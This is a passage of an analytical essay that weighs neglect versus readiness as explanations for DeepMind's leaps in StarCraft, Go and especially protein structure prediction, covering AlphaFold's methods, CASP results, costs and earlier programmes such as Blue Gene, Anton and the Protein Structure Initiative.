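DeepMind's exit also provides a reverse test of the neglect explanation. Progress in StarCraft should have slowed after DeepMind left if money and staff had driven it, but smaller groups should have continued it if the methods were by then good enough for anyone to use.

David Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun in 2019 that an academic institution could probably match AlphaStar's results "if they used their resources effectively". Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with him, added that many academics trained image models on the same kind of hardware. Academics may have used the same type of chip, but AlphaStar's final run probably cost well over a million dollars, excluding salaries.

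By 2023 DeepMind's own researchers sounded less confident. Mathieu and colleagues called building a strong StarCraft II agent "a massive engineering endeavor" and offered their code partly to spare others the work. They also reduced the computing required by training only on about 1.4 million recorded human games. Their best agents won 90 percent of games against the earlier AlphaStar agent that had learned by imitation alone.

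They did not try to show that these agents could beat professionals. They thought games against a wide range of people, including professionals, would be the most informative test but also the hardest to run, so they used a built-in bot and six reference agents. As stronger programs that a newcomer could play against, they name the original AlphaStar and Tencent's TStarBot, neither of which came from a university. This gives the neglect explanation some support, although a short list of possible opponents is not a survey of the field.

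Since 2025, laboratories have returned to games mainly to test general-purpose models. In Kaggle's Game Arena, for example, language models play against one another. These contests can rank the models, but a win over another language model is weak evidence of how either would do against a professional, so the contests don't extend the records of AlphaGo and AlphaStar.

### Whether it was reasonable to leave

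The laboratories had taken up games to develop general methods, so they had good reason to move on. OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it expected to need new algorithms, but found that existing ones worked when run at a much larger scale. It had already used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block. Another year of adding heroes might have produced a more complete Dota player without teaching OpenAI much it could use elsewhere. In Go, others continued the work, as Hassabis and Silver had hoped, and KataGo is one of the results.

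This defence is weaker where the unfinished work concerned the method. The ring attack exposed a fault in programs trained by self-play, the technique that DeepMind hoped to apply to other problems. The fault came to light five years after AlphaGo retired. More exhibition matches would probably not have revealed it, because professionals try to play well and the attack depends on playing badly in a particular way. DeepMind could have stopped competing when it did and still let outside researchers run the program, which was all the access to KataGo that Wang and colleagues needed.

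## Protein structure prediction: a small industrial team and a large academic field

DeepMind's best-known attempt to apply its methods to science is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. David Silver of the AlphaGo team is an author of both main papers about it. Unlike computer Go, protein structure prediction was already a large academic field before DeepMind arrived, so the neglect explanation is harder to apply to it.

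A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had measured structures, while biologists know the amino-acid sequences of billions. A program that could predict a protein's shape from its sequence would close much of that gap.

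### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP has tested such programs every two years since 1994. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020), the organisers spend several months releasing the sequences of about 100 proteins, or parts of proteins, whose measured structures nobody has published yet. Teams have several weeks to submit predictions, which independent scientists then compare with the measurements without knowing who made them. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded the test because methods that looked impressive in papers tended to fail when other people tried them on new proteins. About 100 teams from more than 20 countries took part in 2020, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), and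 the US National Institutes of Health paid part of the running costs.

The main score is *GDT_TS*. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. The score is the average of the four percentages:

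GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

If 40 percent of the residues are within 1 Å, 65 percent within 2 Å, 85 percent within 4 Å and 98 percent within 8 Å, the score is 72. A random prediction scores about 20, one with the right overall shape about 50, and one with an accurate shape about 70. A score above 90 means that nearly all the details are right.

CASP also sorts its targets by difficulty. If a similar protein already has a measured structure, a program can use it as a template. The hardest category, *free modelling*, contains proteins without a template.

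### About ten people against a few hundred

DeepMind first entered CASP in its 13th round, in 2018, and took first place in free modelling. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had entered a program of his own, described the reaction in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), a blog post written just after the conference. By his count, DeepMind had about ten researchers on the problem, while dozens of academic groups had researchers "likely numbering in the (low) hundreds" and decades of experience. He contrasted protein structure prediction with Go, which only a handful of people had worked on and which had no direct uses beyond the game.

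The exact ratio of academics to DeepMind researchers is uncertain. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the main paper on the first AlphaFold, has 19 authors and reports 97 other groups in the contest. Even if all 19 worked full time and there were only 100 academics, the academics outnumbered DeepMind's team by about five to one. One of the 19, David Jones of University College London, was already in the field and had helped to develop some of the academic methods that AlphaFold used.

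The field had many researchers, but companies may have invested little in it. AlQuraishi accused the large drug companies of spending "virtually no resources" on a problem close to their business. He had good contacts in the industry but gave no budgets, so this is an informed impression. If he was right, the field had no large, full-time engineering team when DeepMind entered it. Neglect could therefore still explain DeepMind's success, but only if it means the lack of such a team, because many people had already tried to solve the problem.

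### What the first AlphaFold inherited

AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. Suppose two residues with opposite charges are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may no longer fold properly unless another mutation reverses the other. Over many generations, the two positions tend to change together. A program can look for such pairs by lining up the sequences of related proteins in a table, called a *multiple sequence alignment*, and checking which columns vary together.

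Researchers had the basis of this *co-evolution* method by 1999. According to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), the peer-reviewed version of his post, they could test it only in simulations at the time. The method often needs 100,000 to a million related sequences, and large enough collections didn't exist yet. It started to work on real proteins about a decade later, once biologists had sequenced far more DNA. *Starting at Go* (2023) also links the rise of co-evolution methods to the rapid growth in sequence data. This part of the history fits the readiness explanation well, because a rich laboratory that hired ten programmers in 1999 would still have lacked the sequences.

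The next advance came from image recognition. Jinbo Xu's group, in Chicago, treated the table of co-varying pairs like a picture and used a deep residual network, the kind that later improved AlphaGo Zero, to predict which residues touch. For many years, only about a fifth of the contacts predicted in CASP were correct. In 2016 the best program reached 47 percent, almost double the previous round's figure. AlQuraishi later compared Xu's work to the 2012 breakthrough in which neural networks first clearly beat older methods at recognising images.

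These programs gave a yes-or-no answer for each pair, usually whether the two residues were within 8 Å of each other. A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu published a version that instead gave probabilities for different distances, such as a 10 percent chance that a pair was 4 to 4.5 Å apart. Some people in the field expected him to win CASP with it. DeepMind had also decided to predict distances, and AlQuraishi believed the two groups had reached the idea independently.

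### What DeepMind added in 2018

AlphaFold's network had 220 residual blocks and gave a probability for each of 64 distance ranges, for every pair of residues. Xu's program reduced each set of probabilities to an upper and a lower limit, then passed the limits to standard software that built the shape. DeepMind kept all the probabilities and turned them into a kind of energy, which is low when the distances in a proposed shape are likely ones. Leaving out some smaller terms, the energy is

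V = −Σ [ln P(d | sequence, alignment) − ln P(d | length)],

where the sum runs over all pairs and d is the distance between the two residues of a pair in the proposed shape. The first probability comes from the main network. The second comes from a smaller *reference* network that knows only how long the chain is, and it corrects for distances that are common in any protein.

Suppose the main network gives one pair of residues a 40 percent chance of being about 6 Å apart and a 10 percent chance of being about 12 Å apart, while the reference network gives 5 and 10 percent. The pair then contributes −ln(0.40/0.05), or −2.08, to the energy at 6 Å and zero at 12 Å. The shorter distance has the lower energy, so the program favours shapes in which the two residues are close. A protein of 155 residues has almost 12,000 pairs, and the program has to find one shape that fits most of them.

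It did this by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the angles along the chain to lower the energy. Most successful academic programs instead tried thousands of random changes to short pieces of the chain. DeepMind started in much the same way. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes three systems that the team used in the contest, two of which assembled fragments. According to AlQuraishi, the team discovered halfway through the contest that simple gradient descent worked well enough and mostly switched to it.

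### How far the first version was ahead

AlphaFold predicted 24 of 43 hard targets accurately, compared with 14 for the next best method. A prediction counted as accurate if its TM score, which measures how well the overall shape matches on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.7. AlQuraishi estimated that the best GDT_TS had risen about 1.8 times as much as it usually did from one CASP to the next. The second-best group, led by Yang Zhang, had improved by almost exactly the usual amount, and AlphaFold's lead over that group was nearly as large.

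At 1.8 times the usual rate, the field would make 3.6 years of progress in two years, so the first AlphaFold put it about 1.6 years ahead of trend. Even this small lead depends on the baseline. AlQuraishi averaged the progress from 2012 to 2016, which included one slow round and one fast one. Academics made the gain in the fast round, from 2014 to 2016, which was about as large as AlphaFold's but got few headlines. The first AlphaFold was on schedule compared with that round alone, but very far ahead compared with the decade before 2012, when scores hardly moved. AlQuraishi told readers to take his estimate with "a mountainful of salt", partly because the difficulty of the targets varies between rounds.

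AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas, such as using the whole distribution of distances, and half from sophisticated network engineering. DeepMind's later tests suggest that engineering accounted for more than half. Without the distance predictions, the average TM score fell from about 0.64 to 0.27, but removing the reference correction, which AlQuraishi had counted among the important ideas, made only a slight difference. Fine detail in the distances also mattered little, since accuracy dropped only when the team merged the 64 ranges into fewer than six. The program's success therefore depended mostly on accurate distance predictions, which Senior and colleagues attribute to a combination of network design, training methods and data preparation. But the tests can't fully separate the idea of predicting distances from the work of doing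 it well.

Academic groups already had much of the knowledge. Xu's distances were more informative than Zhang's yes-or-no contacts, but Xu had a fairly simple way to turn them into a shape, while Zhang had an advanced folding program. AlQuraishi thought that the two groups together perhaps knew enough to rival AlphaFold, and that without DeepMind somebody might have combined their methods by 2020, though he called this highly speculative. The third-placed team's success makes his idea more plausible. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, credit that success to deep learning and predicted distances, and their paper has only four authors, all at universities.

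AlQuraishi also reasoned that if half the gain came from simple ideas, academics should be able to catch up quickly, and they did. DeepMind gave enough detail at the conference for many groups to reproduce its results right away, and before the next CASP academics had built trRosetta, a system very similar to the first AlphaFold. These were replications, so they show only how easily the method spread. Xu's and Hou's programs are better evidence that the field was ready, because both groups built them before seeing AlphaFold.

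### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind tried to improve its 2018 system but eventually stopped making progress, according to Scientific American. John Jumper, who led the project, said the team then gave the network the harder task of predicting the finished structure, rather than distances for another program to use. Jumper and colleagues call the result a completely different model. It produces a structure in five main steps.

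1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for similar proteins with measured structures, which it can use as templates. Most other CASP teams began in much the same way.
2. It sets up two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other holds what the network currently estimates about each pair of residues.
3. A part of the network called the *Evoformer* updates both tables in 48 successive blocks. Each table influences the next update of the other.
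4. The *structure module* turns the tables into three-dimensional positions for all the atoms except hydrogen.
5. The network feeds its result back into the start and repeats the process several times, which DeepMind calls *recycling*.

The exchange between the two tables is the largest change from earlier programs, which used the alignment only once. *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021), a commentary by a doctoral student in computational biology, gives an example. The network detects that residues A and B vary together and predicts that they are close. If they are, C and D are probably close too, so the network searches the alignment again for signs that C and D vary together. If it finds some, the predicted structure improves and suggests other pairs to check.

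The network does this with *attention*, which Google researchers made popular for translation in 2017. An attention layer calculates how relevant each part of the input is to every other part and gives the relevant parts more weight. DeepMind arranged this calculation in triangles for the table of pairs, because the distances between any three points have to be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 Å apart. The first AlphaFold could predict a set of distances that no real object could have, and the folding step then had to find a compromise. The triangles make the new network less likely to produce such contradictions in the first place.

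The structure module treats each residue as a separate piece with its own position and rotation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them in several rounds. It can temporarily break the chain to correct every part at once. Its attention layers use distances that stay the same however the whole protein is turned, so it doesn't have to relearn each protein from every angle.

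Jumper and colleagues also examined the structure the network had reached after each of its 48 blocks. For one bacterial protein, it found the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the shape through nearly all of them. A network with far fewer blocks might have predicted the first structure correctly but not the second.

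During training, DeepMind compared the final positions with the measured ones and adjusted the whole network to reduce the error, which researchers call *end-to-end* training. In 2018 the network had learned only to predict distances and angles well, which is not quite the same as producing a good structure. The team also used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences that had none, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. Unlike the results of self-play games, these structures might be wrong, and the team had only the network's own confidence to judge them by.

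### The results of 2020

AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). The first AlphaFold had done best on about a third of its targets, which was already unusual. About two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored above 90, where the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in laboratory measurements. On moderately difficult proteins, the best other team typically scored 75 and AlphaFold 2 about 90.

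Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold's median error for the main chain of atoms was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein. The organisers rated the 2020 targets as harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets can't explain the high scores.

Only five of the 93 predictions that AlQuraishi examined scored below 70. Three of these were for proteins that belonged to larger complexes, whose other parts AlphaFold 2 did not take into account. The structures of the other two came from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often applied to proteins with no single fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 also becomes much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It therefore did not solve the original problem of predicting a structure from one sequence alone.

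### People and computing

The main paper has 34 authors, and AlQuraishi counted 18 joint first authors on the team's CASP abstract. If those 18 worked full time for the two years between the contests, at the $400,000 per person per year assumed for the game projects, they cost $14.4 million. The true figure could be much lower if some joined late, or higher if the other authors did much of the work.

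The final training was cheap by comparison. A run used 128 TPU cores, or 16 of the eight-core boards that Google rents out, for about 11 days. Those 4,224 board-hours would cost $10,000 to $34,000 at the prices used for AlphaStar. DeepMind trained one network to produce the additional examples and then five for the contest. If each needed a complete run, the six runs cost about $61,000 to $203,000 in total, around a third of the estimate for the poker program Libratus. AlphaStar's final run used 16 times as many board-hours as all six.

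A well-equipped university group could have paid for training on that scale. But the estimate leaves out everything DeepMind tried and abandoned, which was probably the larger expense for AlphaFold 2. *AlphaFold 2 is here* points to dozens of small design choices that seem to make sense only as the result of repeated experiments, and concludes that an academic group with similar ideas would not have had the computing power or the engineers to make them work. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how many full training runs it took to settle on the design, so outsiders can only guess at the cost of the search.

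Making predictions also took a lot of computing power at first. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the contest version used 5 to 40 GPUs for hours or days on each protein, which AlQuraishi thought was "an insane amount". DeepMind later found it could skip much of this work with almost no loss of accuracy. The released version takes about one minute on a single GPU to produce each model of a 384-residue protein.

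### AlQuraishi's forecast

After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi wrote that if the faster trend continued, programs might get the overall shape right in about four years, averaging a GDT_TS of about 85. He doubted the trend would continue, because the entry of a company like DeepMind into a field is a one-time event. He expected the details to take much longer. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he recalled having thought in 2018 that scores above 90 for most targets would take another ten years.

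AlphaFold 2 reached that level in two years, most of a decade sooner than he had forecast. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed its median score was about 80. After learning the actual score, he wrote that he had never expected to see "a scientific advance so rapid".

An eight-year lead would be close to Christiano's estimate of about ten years for Go. But Christiano extrapolated from a record of playing strength, while AlQuraishi relied on judgement and, by his own account, never wrote the longer forecast down, so he may remember it as more pessimistic than it was. His published forecast, a score of about 85 in 2022, is firmer evidence. AlphaFold 2 passed that level in 2020, which gives a lead of at least two years. The other teams' results also suggest the lead was real, since they had two years to build on DeepMind's first method and still finished far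 behind.

### Why the two jumps differ

| | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the main paper | 19 | 34 |
| Best prediction on | about a third of targets | 88 of 97 targets |
| What the network predicts | distances and angles | the finished structure |
| Closest academic work | Xu's group had a similar method | other groups had separate parts of the design |
| Lead over trend or forecast | about 1.6 years | at least 2 years, perhaps 8 |

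With the first AlphaFold, DeepMind seems to have moved faster in a direction the field was already going. Other groups had the same data and similar networks, and at least one had the same main idea. Xu told Scientific American that DeepMind's approach was broadly similar to those of other teams that used AI. Without DeepMind, academics would probably have reached the same accuracy by about 2020.

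The second jump needed a new design. DeepMind's money and staff had not been enough to get past the plateau while the team kept extending the old system. This counts against a simple version of the neglect explanation, in which a rich newcomer only has to collect easy gains. Most of the lead in Go also came from later versions, but those versions improved a program that already worked very well.

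New data doesn't explain the second jump either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by 30 April 2018, before the first AlphaFold competed. Larger sequence collections did help, since the average score fell by 6.1 points when the team removed two big databases that include sequences from soil and seawater. But DeepMind had released one of them to the public, several other CASP teams used it, and removing either one alone lowered the score by less than a point. Rivals could therefore have trained on nearly the same material.

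Several of the ideas in AlphaFold 2 were also already in use. Attention had been common in language research since 2017. AlQuraishi and another academic group had each built an end-to-end program by 2018, though neither was competitive, because both used much less evolutionary information. AlQuraishi's laboratory had spent two years working on networks that handle rotation as AlphaFold 2 does, and he wrote that the networks' heavy computing needs had slowed his group down.

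Most of the ingredients existed by 2018, as the readiness explanation requires, yet no small team came close in 2020, as the neglect explanation predicts. Both explanations can hold if few groups were able to combine the ingredients and test hundreds of variations. AlQuraishi gives the most credit to the particular people on the team, then to DeepMind's close coordination, and he warns against treating the researchers as interchangeable. If he is right about the people, another company with the same budget might have met the same obstacle and failed to get past it.

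AlQuraishi thought the design had solved the central intellectual problem and left mainly engineering. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, by a student, presents it as less original. The student was disappointed to find no deep insight about proteins in DeepMind's paper, only clever ideas and superb engineering, and recalled that a colleague had worked out the main elements soon after the contest. However, that colleague had already seen DeepMind's results and a diagram of its system. Nobody outside DeepMind is known to have put these elements together before the contest.

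### After the code came out

DeepMind published the paper and the code in July 2021, about eight months after the contest. Its talk at the conference had disappointed AlQuraishi because it contained almost no technical detail, whereas DeepMind had been open in 2018. Before the code was released, academics used the ideas presented at the conference to build RoseTTAFold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) reports that RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

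The release let other laboratories use and change AlphaFold 2. *AlphaFold 2 is here* reports that the software couldn't run on a laptop but produced predictions on an ordinary research server, after a 2.5-terabyte download of databases. Biologists who only want to look up a structure don't need to run it, because DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute maintain a free database of predictions. By 2023 the database covered more than 214 million sequences (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*).

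DeepMind did not enter the next round, CASP15, in 2022, but many of the leading teams built on its code. With structure prediction for single proteins largely solved, attention moved to complexes, in which several proteins fit together. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* (Lensink, Brysbaert and colleagues, 2023) assessed that part of the contest, and its long author list includes many of the academic groups that took part. The field's main tool and main problem had changed, but it had not emptied of researchers, which AlQuraishi had feared might happen.

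DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It published the paper in May 2024 without the code and let outsiders use the program only through a website with daily limits. Many scientists protested that they could not check or extend the work. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the trained network to academics on request, for non-commercial use. By then, teams had submitted their predictions for CASP16, so they competed without being able to modify AlphaFold 3.

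## Large protein-folding programmes that came before AlphaFold

Protein research as a whole was not short of money, although AlQuraishi complained that drug companies spent almost nothing on structure prediction. From 1999 onward, IBM, the US government and a private laboratory in New York each funded a large programme connected with protein folding. The IBM and government programmes had together cost about $850 million by 2010. If the field had lacked only money and full-time teams, one of these programmes might have produced accurate predictions well before DeepMind arrived.

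That test is only fair to a programme that was trying to make predictions, and "protein folding" refers to at least two problems. One is structure prediction, which means working out what shape a chain of amino acids ends up in. The other is explaining how the chain gets there, including which parts form first, how long each stage takes and where the process can go wrong. AlphaFold made great progress on the first. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that the second was still unsolved and might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

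A simulation that correctly follows a protein until it finishes folding also gives its final shape, so simulation was one possible way to predict a protein's structure, though it took a very large amount of computing.

| | Blue Gene | Protein Structure Initiative | D. E. Shaw Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | IBM | US National Institutes of Health | private |
| Dates | announced in 1999, prototypes in use by 2004 | 2000 to 2015 | first Anton machine designed by 2007, main results from 2010 |
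| Budget | $100 million | $270 million in the first five years, about $750 million by 2010 | not public |
| People | 52 authors on the 2001 plan | nine centres at first, later four large ones and several smaller ones | 11 authors on the 2010 paper |
| Aim | understand how proteins fold | measure many new structures | simulate how proteins fold and move |

### Molecular dynamics

IBM and D. E. Shaw Research both used *molecular dynamics*, which calculates the movement of every atom in a protein and in the water around it. Germain, Fitch and Rayshubskiy (2005), in *Blue Matter on Blue Gene/L*, describe the basic cycle:

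1. The program uses the current positions of the atoms to calculate the force on each one.
2. It applies Newton's laws of motion to find each atom's position and velocity a tiny moment later.
3. It calculates the forces again from the new positions, and so on.

The forces come from a *force field*, a set of formulas for the ways atoms pull and push on one another. Some formulas cover stretched, bent and twisted bonds, and others cover electric charge. A common one gives the energy of two unbonded atoms at a distance r:

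U = 4ε[(σ/r)^12 − (σ/r)^6],

where σ depends on the size of the atoms and ε on how strongly they attract each other. The energy is lowest, at −ε, when r is about 1.12σ. If the atoms move closer, to 0.9σ, it jumps to about 6.6ε, so they push each other apart. These formulas only approximate real atoms, and a small error can make the wrong shape look stable.

Each time step has to be shorter than the fastest vibrations of bonded atoms, which usually limits it to one or two femtoseconds. (A femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds.) Folding is far slower. Dennis Newns of IBM gave a typical time of about a millisecond in IT World Canada's *Blue Gene to bridge petaflop performance*. At two femtoseconds a step, one millisecond requires

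10^-3 / (2 × 10^-15) = 5 × 10^11 steps,

or 500 billion. In 2005, when Suits, Pitman and colleagues published *Overview of molecular dynamics techniques and early scientific results*, a typical simulation had about ten million.

Adding processors helps less than one might expect, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. A large computer can divide the atoms among its processors, but it has to compute the steps in order. To finish 500 billion steps in a year, it would have to complete about 16,000 every second, and the processors would have to exchange data during each step.

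### Blue Gene

IBM announced Blue Gene in December 1999, two years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. It planned a machine with more than a million processors, 1,000 times as powerful as Deep Blue. Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999) reported that the machine would tackle "the protein-folding problem" and that a solution would lead to new drugs and designer proteins. In *Blue Gene* (2001), IBM's Allen, Almasi and colleagues described two aims: to learn how proteins fold by simulating them on a large scale, and to try out new designs for computers with very many processors. Learning how proteins fold is a different goal from predicting their structures, which readers of the Salon article could easily have thought IBM was promising.

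Even the planned machine might have been too slow to simulate a typical protein folding. TechGlimpse's *IBM’s Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery* reproduces a rough estimate, apparently from IBM, that a computer doing 10^15 operations a second would take three years to simulate 100 microseconds. At that rate, the millisecond Newns gave would take 30 years. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, since it seems to include forces between every pair of 32,000 atoms, and practical programs leave out most short-range forces between distant atoms. Still, by 2005 Germain and colleagues were aiming for simulations of hundreds of nanoseconds to microseconds, at most a few thousandths of a millisecond.

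For the project's first folding experiment, Suits and colleagues ran 237 short, independent simulations of a fragment of 16 amino acids, starting from different shapes, instead of long simulations. They sorted the shapes into groups and measured how often the fragment moved from one group to another, which in theory is enough to calculate how fast it folds. For example, if an unfolded chain has a one in 1,000 chance of folding in any nanosecond, it takes about a microsecond to fold on average, and researchers can work that out without simulating a whole microsecond in one run. The method suits a machine with many processors, but it depends on sorting the shapes well. Much of this early research ran on ordinary IBM computers because Blue Gene wasn't ready.

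Blue Gene succeeded as a computer, and a version at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was the fastest in the world from November 2004 until November 2007. IBM had wanted a general machine from early on. Crease (2003), in *IBM gears up to gene challenge*, reported that the company was already looking for users in climate research, finance, weapons research and earthquake prediction. The $100 million that IBM's *Blue Gene* gives as the cost of developing the computer therefore wasn't a budget for protein research. IBM's researchers later used Blue Gene to study misfolded proteins and how antibodies bind to influenza, according to Zhou, in *Biomolecular modeling with Blue Gene*. This work was useful, but it didn't provide AlphaFold's data or method.

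### D. E. Shaw Research and Anton

David Shaw, a former Columbia University professor, founded D. E. Shaw Research as an independent institute. Its team designed a computer called Anton only for molecular dynamics. Shaw (2007) describes a machine with 512 identical chips. Specialised circuits do the slowest parts of the calculation, while a programmable section of each chip handles the rest, so that chemists can still improve the force field.

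In October 2010, Shaw and ten colleagues published Anton's results in *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins*. Anton had simulated a full millisecond of the motion of a protein called BPTI. The paper reports that the longest previously published simulation of this kind had covered 10 microseconds and taken more than three months on a supercomputer. At that speed, a millisecond would have taken over 25 years.

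BPTI was already folded when that record run began, and the simulation followed it as it moved among a few slightly different shapes. The folding results came from shorter runs of two very small proteins. One of them, FiP35, has about 35 amino acids. Starting from a fully stretched chain, it folded after 38 microseconds to within about 1 Å of the experimentally measured structure. In two further runs of 100 microseconds each, it folded eight times and unfolded seven times. The average folding time was about 10 microseconds, compared with 14 in experiments, and the parts of the protein formed in the same order each time.

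Along with speed, an improved force field contributed to this success. Another group's 10-microsecond simulation of FiP35 had failed to reach the right shape, and later studies attributed the failure to the force field. The improved version used by Shaw's team still had faults, and the protein's melting temperature in the simulation was about 40 °C too high. The team also warned that success with two proteins did not guarantee success with others.

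A second paper, *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), partly answered that doubt. The same laboratory simulated 12 small proteins with a single force field, in runs of 100 microseconds to a millisecond, and all 12 folded into roughly the shapes known from experiments. But these were among the smallest and fastest-folding proteins known. Many proteins in CASP have several times as many amino acids and fold much more slowly, so Anton was not a practical way to predict their structures.

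Anton was far ahead of the trend when judged by its own goal. The longest simulations had grown from about 1 microsecond in 1998 to 10 microseconds in 2008. At that rate, the field would have reached a millisecond in 2028, which puts Anton 18 years early. Two records are weak evidence of a trend, but Anton would still have been about 11 years early if the length had doubled every two years after 2008. Even that lead is at least as large as Christiano's estimate for Go.

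Anton is good evidence for part of the neglect explanation. A well-funded team concentrated on one calculation, designed its chips and software together, and produced a very sudden jump in simulation length. IBM's project also had a large budget, but it built a general-purpose computer and got no comparable jump. The cost of Anton's jump is unknown because private companies in the United States don't have to publish their accounts.

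Anton's clearest link to AlphaFold is John Jumper, who was one of Shaw's co-authors in 2010 and later led the work on AlphaFold 2. He may have brought valuable experience with him, but AlphaFold 2 learned from measured structures instead of simulating how proteins fold. AlQuraishi admitted that in 2018 he might have called AlphaFold 2's level of accuracy impossible without physics-based methods like molecular dynamics.

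### The Protein Structure Initiative

The Protein Structure Initiative paid laboratories to measure protein structures, mostly with X-rays. This kind of work, called *structural genomics*, treats measurement as a production line instead of a separate research project for each protein. *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline*, an article about one of the Initiative's centres, gives the main goal as making the structures of most proteins "readily obtainable from knowledge of their corresponding DNA sequences". The centres would measure a few members of each protein family, and computers would model the rest using those structures as templates. The Initiative was therefore meant to make prediction easier without having to solve the hard cases that lack a template.

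John Norvell, director of the Protein Structure Initiative, described a ten-year plan costing $600 million. In *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*, he counted 1,200 structures from the first five years for $270 million, or $225,000 each, including the development of equipment and methods. By 2010 the total had reached about 4,800 structures and $750 million, so the later ones cost roughly $130,000 each, which critics still thought was too much.

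Even the final number of structures the Initiative produced is uncertain. Michalska and Joachimiak (2021) give more than 9,400 in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*. RCSB PDB, which runs the US branch of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, gives nearly 7,000 in *Structural Biology Highlights*. The lower figure seems more likely, because the centres that Michalska and Joachimiak list under the Initiative account for only about 6,900.

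Jumper and colleagues put the number of proteins with measured structures at around 100,000, so the Initiative supplied at most about 7 percent of them by the lower count and 9 percent by the higher one. The share could be lower because some of the Initiative's structures may show the same protein. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the public archive, so the Initiative's share of the training data was probably about as large.

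But a count of structures understates the Initiative's value. Many structures in the archive are close variants of proteins that scientists had already measured, and a network learns less from another variant than from the first member of a new family. The Initiative deliberately looked for new families, and by early 2008 it had supplied about 40 percent of the novel structures added over the previous seven years.

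Michalska and Joachimiak go further, saying structural genomics "enormously improved" the predictions in the 2020 CASP. Both worked at a structural genomics centre, and they don't report how a network performs when trained without these structures. The archive was also growing quickly for other reasons. It received 2,814 new structures in 2001 and 10,819 in 2016, while the Initiative averaged about 460 a year. Without the Initiative, AlphaFold would still have had many structures to train on, though probably with less variety.

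Japan also paid for such data. Its Protein 3000 project set out to measure 3,000 structures in five years and produced 3,199. *The evolution of structural genomics* credits it with 1,192 distinct protein families, compared with 597 for the American programme by the same measure. Protein 3000 was the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and critics there, too, questioned how it had spent the money.

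### Was the field short of investment?

Protein folding in the broad sense was not a neglected field. By 2010, the Initiative alone had spent about 50 times the estimated $14.4 million in salaries for AlphaFold 2. Even if DeepMind's whole project cost several times its salaries, it was still far cheaper. DeepMind also got the measured structures free. Its small team succeeded partly because governments had spent decades paying for data, which supports the readiness explanation.

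The neglect explanation still holds if the field is defined more narrowly. Christiano would define it by its goal, here predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. None of the three programmes paid for a large, full-time team to write and test software for that purpose. IBM and D. E. Shaw Research wanted to understand how proteins fold and move, and the Initiative wanted more measurements. So AlQuraishi could be right that companies neglected prediction, even while far more money went into related research.

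The programmes are therefore weak evidence about what IBM or the US government would have achieved by spending the same money on prediction software. They are better evidence that a large budget for protein folding would not produce accurate predictions as a by-product. Anton came closest to a direct test because its simulations reached correct structures, but only for very small proteins and on a computer built solely for such simulations.

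## Small teams that matched or overtook industrial systems

Large budgets for protein research failed to produce accurate structure predictions, while some small teams have matched or passed a large company's system with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A small team's success weakens the neglect explanation more if the team came first, because the budget of a first result is better evidence of what the problem required than the budget of a replication.

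### Copies of AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published the method behind AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero but did not release the programs, so anyone who wanted one had to train their own version. Facebook did this with ELF OpenGo, whose seven authors included Yuandong Tian, who had worked on darkforest. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), ELF OpenGo beat professional players, and a rival project, Leela Zero, ran on GPU time donated by volunteers. Tencent also built a copy, PhoenixGo, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the company released a trained network.

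*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, the copy of AlphaZero that needed the least computing power. Wu wrote it alone while working at the trading firm Jane Street.

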